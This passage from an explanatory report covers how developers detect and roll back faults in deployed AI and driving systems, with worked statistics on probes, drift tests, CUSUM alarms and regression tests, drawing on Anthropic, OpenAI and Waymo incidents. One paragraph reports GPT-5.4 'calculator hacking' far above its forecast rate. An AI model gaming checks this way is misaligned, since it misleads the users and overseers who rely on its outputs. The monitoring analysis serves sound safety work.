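Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and had released changes to small groups first. The benchmarks missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also too noisy to detect faults that affected few requests. If a request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail on the wrong server, and 0.8% of requests go there, average accuracy falls by only 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could not reliably detect that drop. Questions sent directly to a correctly configured server would show no drop.

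Users' first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation. More frequent and persistent complaints led Anthropic to open an investigation in late August. Staff did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's routine change to the routing. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users had not reported them.

### Comparing forecasts with live results

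A developer can shorten these delays by recording before release how often it expects each fault to occur, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation.

For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35. A sample of 20,000 live replies would contain three or more cases only about 0.5% of the time at the forecast rate, but about 97% of the time at the real rate. An alarm set at three cases would therefore probably have revealed the forecasting error once OpenAI had graded 20,000 replies.

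Smaller errors need a looser threshold, because forecasts are uncertain too. About half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5. With 20 categories, an alarm set at that size would go off about ten times after an ordinary release.

A developer can act on serious violations after very few cases. If Waymo had expected one school-bus violation a month across its fleet, three or more in two weeks would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. At the pace of the 12 citations, the third violation would usually occur within two weeks, well before the October 30 decision to deploy a fix. Even one case is good reason to investigate, since a car should never pass a school bus that is loading children.

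The developer also needs to break down the results by any category a fault might be limited to, such as software version, city, server type or session length. Suppose users normally give 2% of replies a thumbs-down, but 6% when the request goes to the wrong server. If 8,000 of a million requests were misrouted, total thumbs-downs would rise from 20,000 to 20,320, which is easy to overlook. Among the misrouted requests alone, they would rise from an expected 160 to 480.

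### Probe questions and unannounced changes

Probe questions are fixed questions that the developer sends through the live service at regular intervals. They go through the same routing, instructions and hardware as users' requests, unlike tests run before release. Anthropic said after the 2025 incidents that it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

Probes should come from many accounts. If the service keeps sending each account to the same server, a developer with one test account could repeat the probes and never reach a faulty server. If 0.8% of accounts are affected, 100 independent accounts would have about a 55% chance of including at least one affected account. The probes should also include long and resumed sessions, since a single short question would never have triggered the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

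A company that builds a product on someone else's model has a harder problem, because it sees only the replies and the provider may not announce a change. It can still test whether the replies have changed:

1. Choose prompts with short answers on which the model is undecided. A question that the model always answers the same way will rarely reveal a small change.
2. Ask each question several hundred times over several days, with the same settings, to establish a reference.
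3. Ask again later and compare the shares of each answer.

Suppose the model answered "yes" 300 times out of 500 in the reference period and 350 times out of 500 this week. The difference between the shares is 0.10 and its standard error is about 0.030, so

z = 0.10 / 0.030 ≈ 3.3

An unchanged model would produce a difference that large about once in 1,000 comparisons. For longer replies, the company can use a permutation test. The company measures a property of each reply, such as its length or whether its code runs, and calculates the difference between the old and new averages. It then divides all the replies at random into two groups 1,000 times, calculating the difference between the groups each time. If only five of the 1,000 random divisions produce a difference as large as the real one, the replies have probably changed.

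These tests can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse. Moving the model to different chips, for example, might change its answers slightly without lowering their quality, so the company needs questions with known correct answers to measure quality. It must also test the product that people use. The Claude Code faults did not affect Anthropic's programming interface, so even a perfect test of that interface would have missed them.

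Outsiders may not know about a repair. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a November 24 email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix for the school-bus violations. Every affected car had received one a week earlier.

### User reports and false alarms

User reports led Anthropic to both groups of faults, and the company credits people who used the feedback command or published examples it could reproduce. A user report is most useful if the program automatically attaches the software version, settings, server and time. Engineers can then check whether the complaints share a cause, instead of reading thousands of messages in which users write only that the model seems worse.

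Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which made Anthropic's confirmation of 56.5 hours of degraded service notable. A user may think a model has declined after getting several bad answers by chance or trying harder tasks. A developer who investigated every complaint as a regression would waste a lot of time, but the early complaints in August 2025 show the risk of dismissing them.

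Automatic alarms have the same problem. With 20 independent probes a day and a 5% threshold, staff would get an average of one false alarm a day and would soon ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold would delay detection of a small decline.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, handles this better because it adds up small deviations over time. Suppose a service normally gets 50 complaints a day, and the developer wants to detect an increase to 60. It calculates

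S today = max(0, S yesterday + complaints today − 55)

and raises an alarm when S goes above 35. On normal days S usually falls back to zero, since 50 is less than 55. After the increase it grows by about five a day. The alternative is an alarm on any single day with more than 71 complaints:

| Rule | Average time to detect the increase | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| More than 71 complaints in one day | About 2 weeks | About 16 months |
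| Cumulative sum above 35 | About 8 days | Roughly 10 years |

The cumulative sum detects the fault faster and with fewer false alarms in this example because the fault persists. The two rules would detect a sudden jump to 100 complaints about equally fast.

The table assumes that complaints vary only by chance. In practice, they also depend on the day of the week, the number of users and the news. The underlying rate of misbehavior can also drift during a single deployment. The developer can account for some of this by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for a few weeks after the release. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the new version is probably not the cause. This comparison cannot detect a fault in servers that both versions use.

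### What makes a rollback work

A rollback works best when the developer knows which change caused the fault, still has everything the old version needs, and can restore it without losing something more important. Anthropic reversed the change that caused the stray characters, and OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day.

Overlapping changes make it harder to tell which one to reverse. In August 2025, reversing one of Anthropic's changes would have left the other faults in place, so complaints would have continued and someone might have concluded that the reversed change was harmless. Releasing changes separately and recording exactly when each one reached each group of users makes a faulty change easier to identify.

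A repair can also remove something that other parts of the system depend on. Anthropic's engineers removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding another bug. Before removing an old workaround, a developer should test the system both with and without it.

Restoring an old version also removes the improvements made since. Waymo deployed a targeted fix instead of returning the fleet to the software from before August 20. Its recall report does not explain that choice, but the August release may have contained improvements that Waymo wanted to keep. The fix arrived with other changes to behavior around school buses, so it was a new candidate that also needed testing. Waymo deployed it gradually, which limited the damage if the fix was faulty but left other cars with the known fault for up to 12 more days. The last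 citation linked to the fault came nine days after the rollout began.

Sometimes there is no good version to restore. In 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo had no software remedy yet, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Waymo issued another recall that year because cars had entered closed construction zones on freeways, and NHTSA records that the company restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix.

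Limits like these can take effect quickly, but the developer must decide when to lift them. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 more incidents between October 1 and November 9, 2026, none of which caused a collision or injury. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The earlier remedy may have been incomplete, or the cars may have entered the lanes for a different reason, as with the school buses.

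Austin's school district had requested such a limit in November 2025, asking Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers and cited 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

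The pedestrian figure was a reason to keep the cars in service generally, but not a strong reason to keep them near school buses while a known fault remained. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars when school buses were running or, as Koopman suggests, used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. A developer can avoid this argument during an incident by deciding before release what evidence will trigger a rollback or restriction, and who can order it.

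### Turning an incident into a permanent test

To reproduce an incident, the developer may need the software version, the settings and the state of other systems as well as the input. A transcript of one bad reply from Claude Code would not have been enough to reproduce the deletion of its reasoning, because the cause was a break earlier in the session.

The developer then runs the new test on the faulty version. If that version passes, the test does not reproduce the fault and will give false reassurance later. The version from before the fault and the repaired version should both pass. After the 2025 incidents, Anthropic used this principle to develop tests that could more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one.

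Anthropic also checked whether its automated code reviewer could have found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. This test covered only one known bug, and a reviewer that objected to every change would also have passed, so the developer should check how often the reviewer flags working code.

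In variations on the school-bus test, the simulated bus could stop on either side of the road, extend its arm late or stand partly hidden behind another vehicle. Other drivers could pass it illegally, as they did in Austin in January. Some versions should include a wrong answer from the remote worker, and others a long wait with another priority vehicle behind the car. To pass the test in any version, the car must stay where it is until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its arm.

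The developer should run the finished test after retraining and after changes to instructions, routing or remote assistance. It can also add an alarm for the same failure to its live monitoring, because another car may pass a school bus for a reason the test does not cover.
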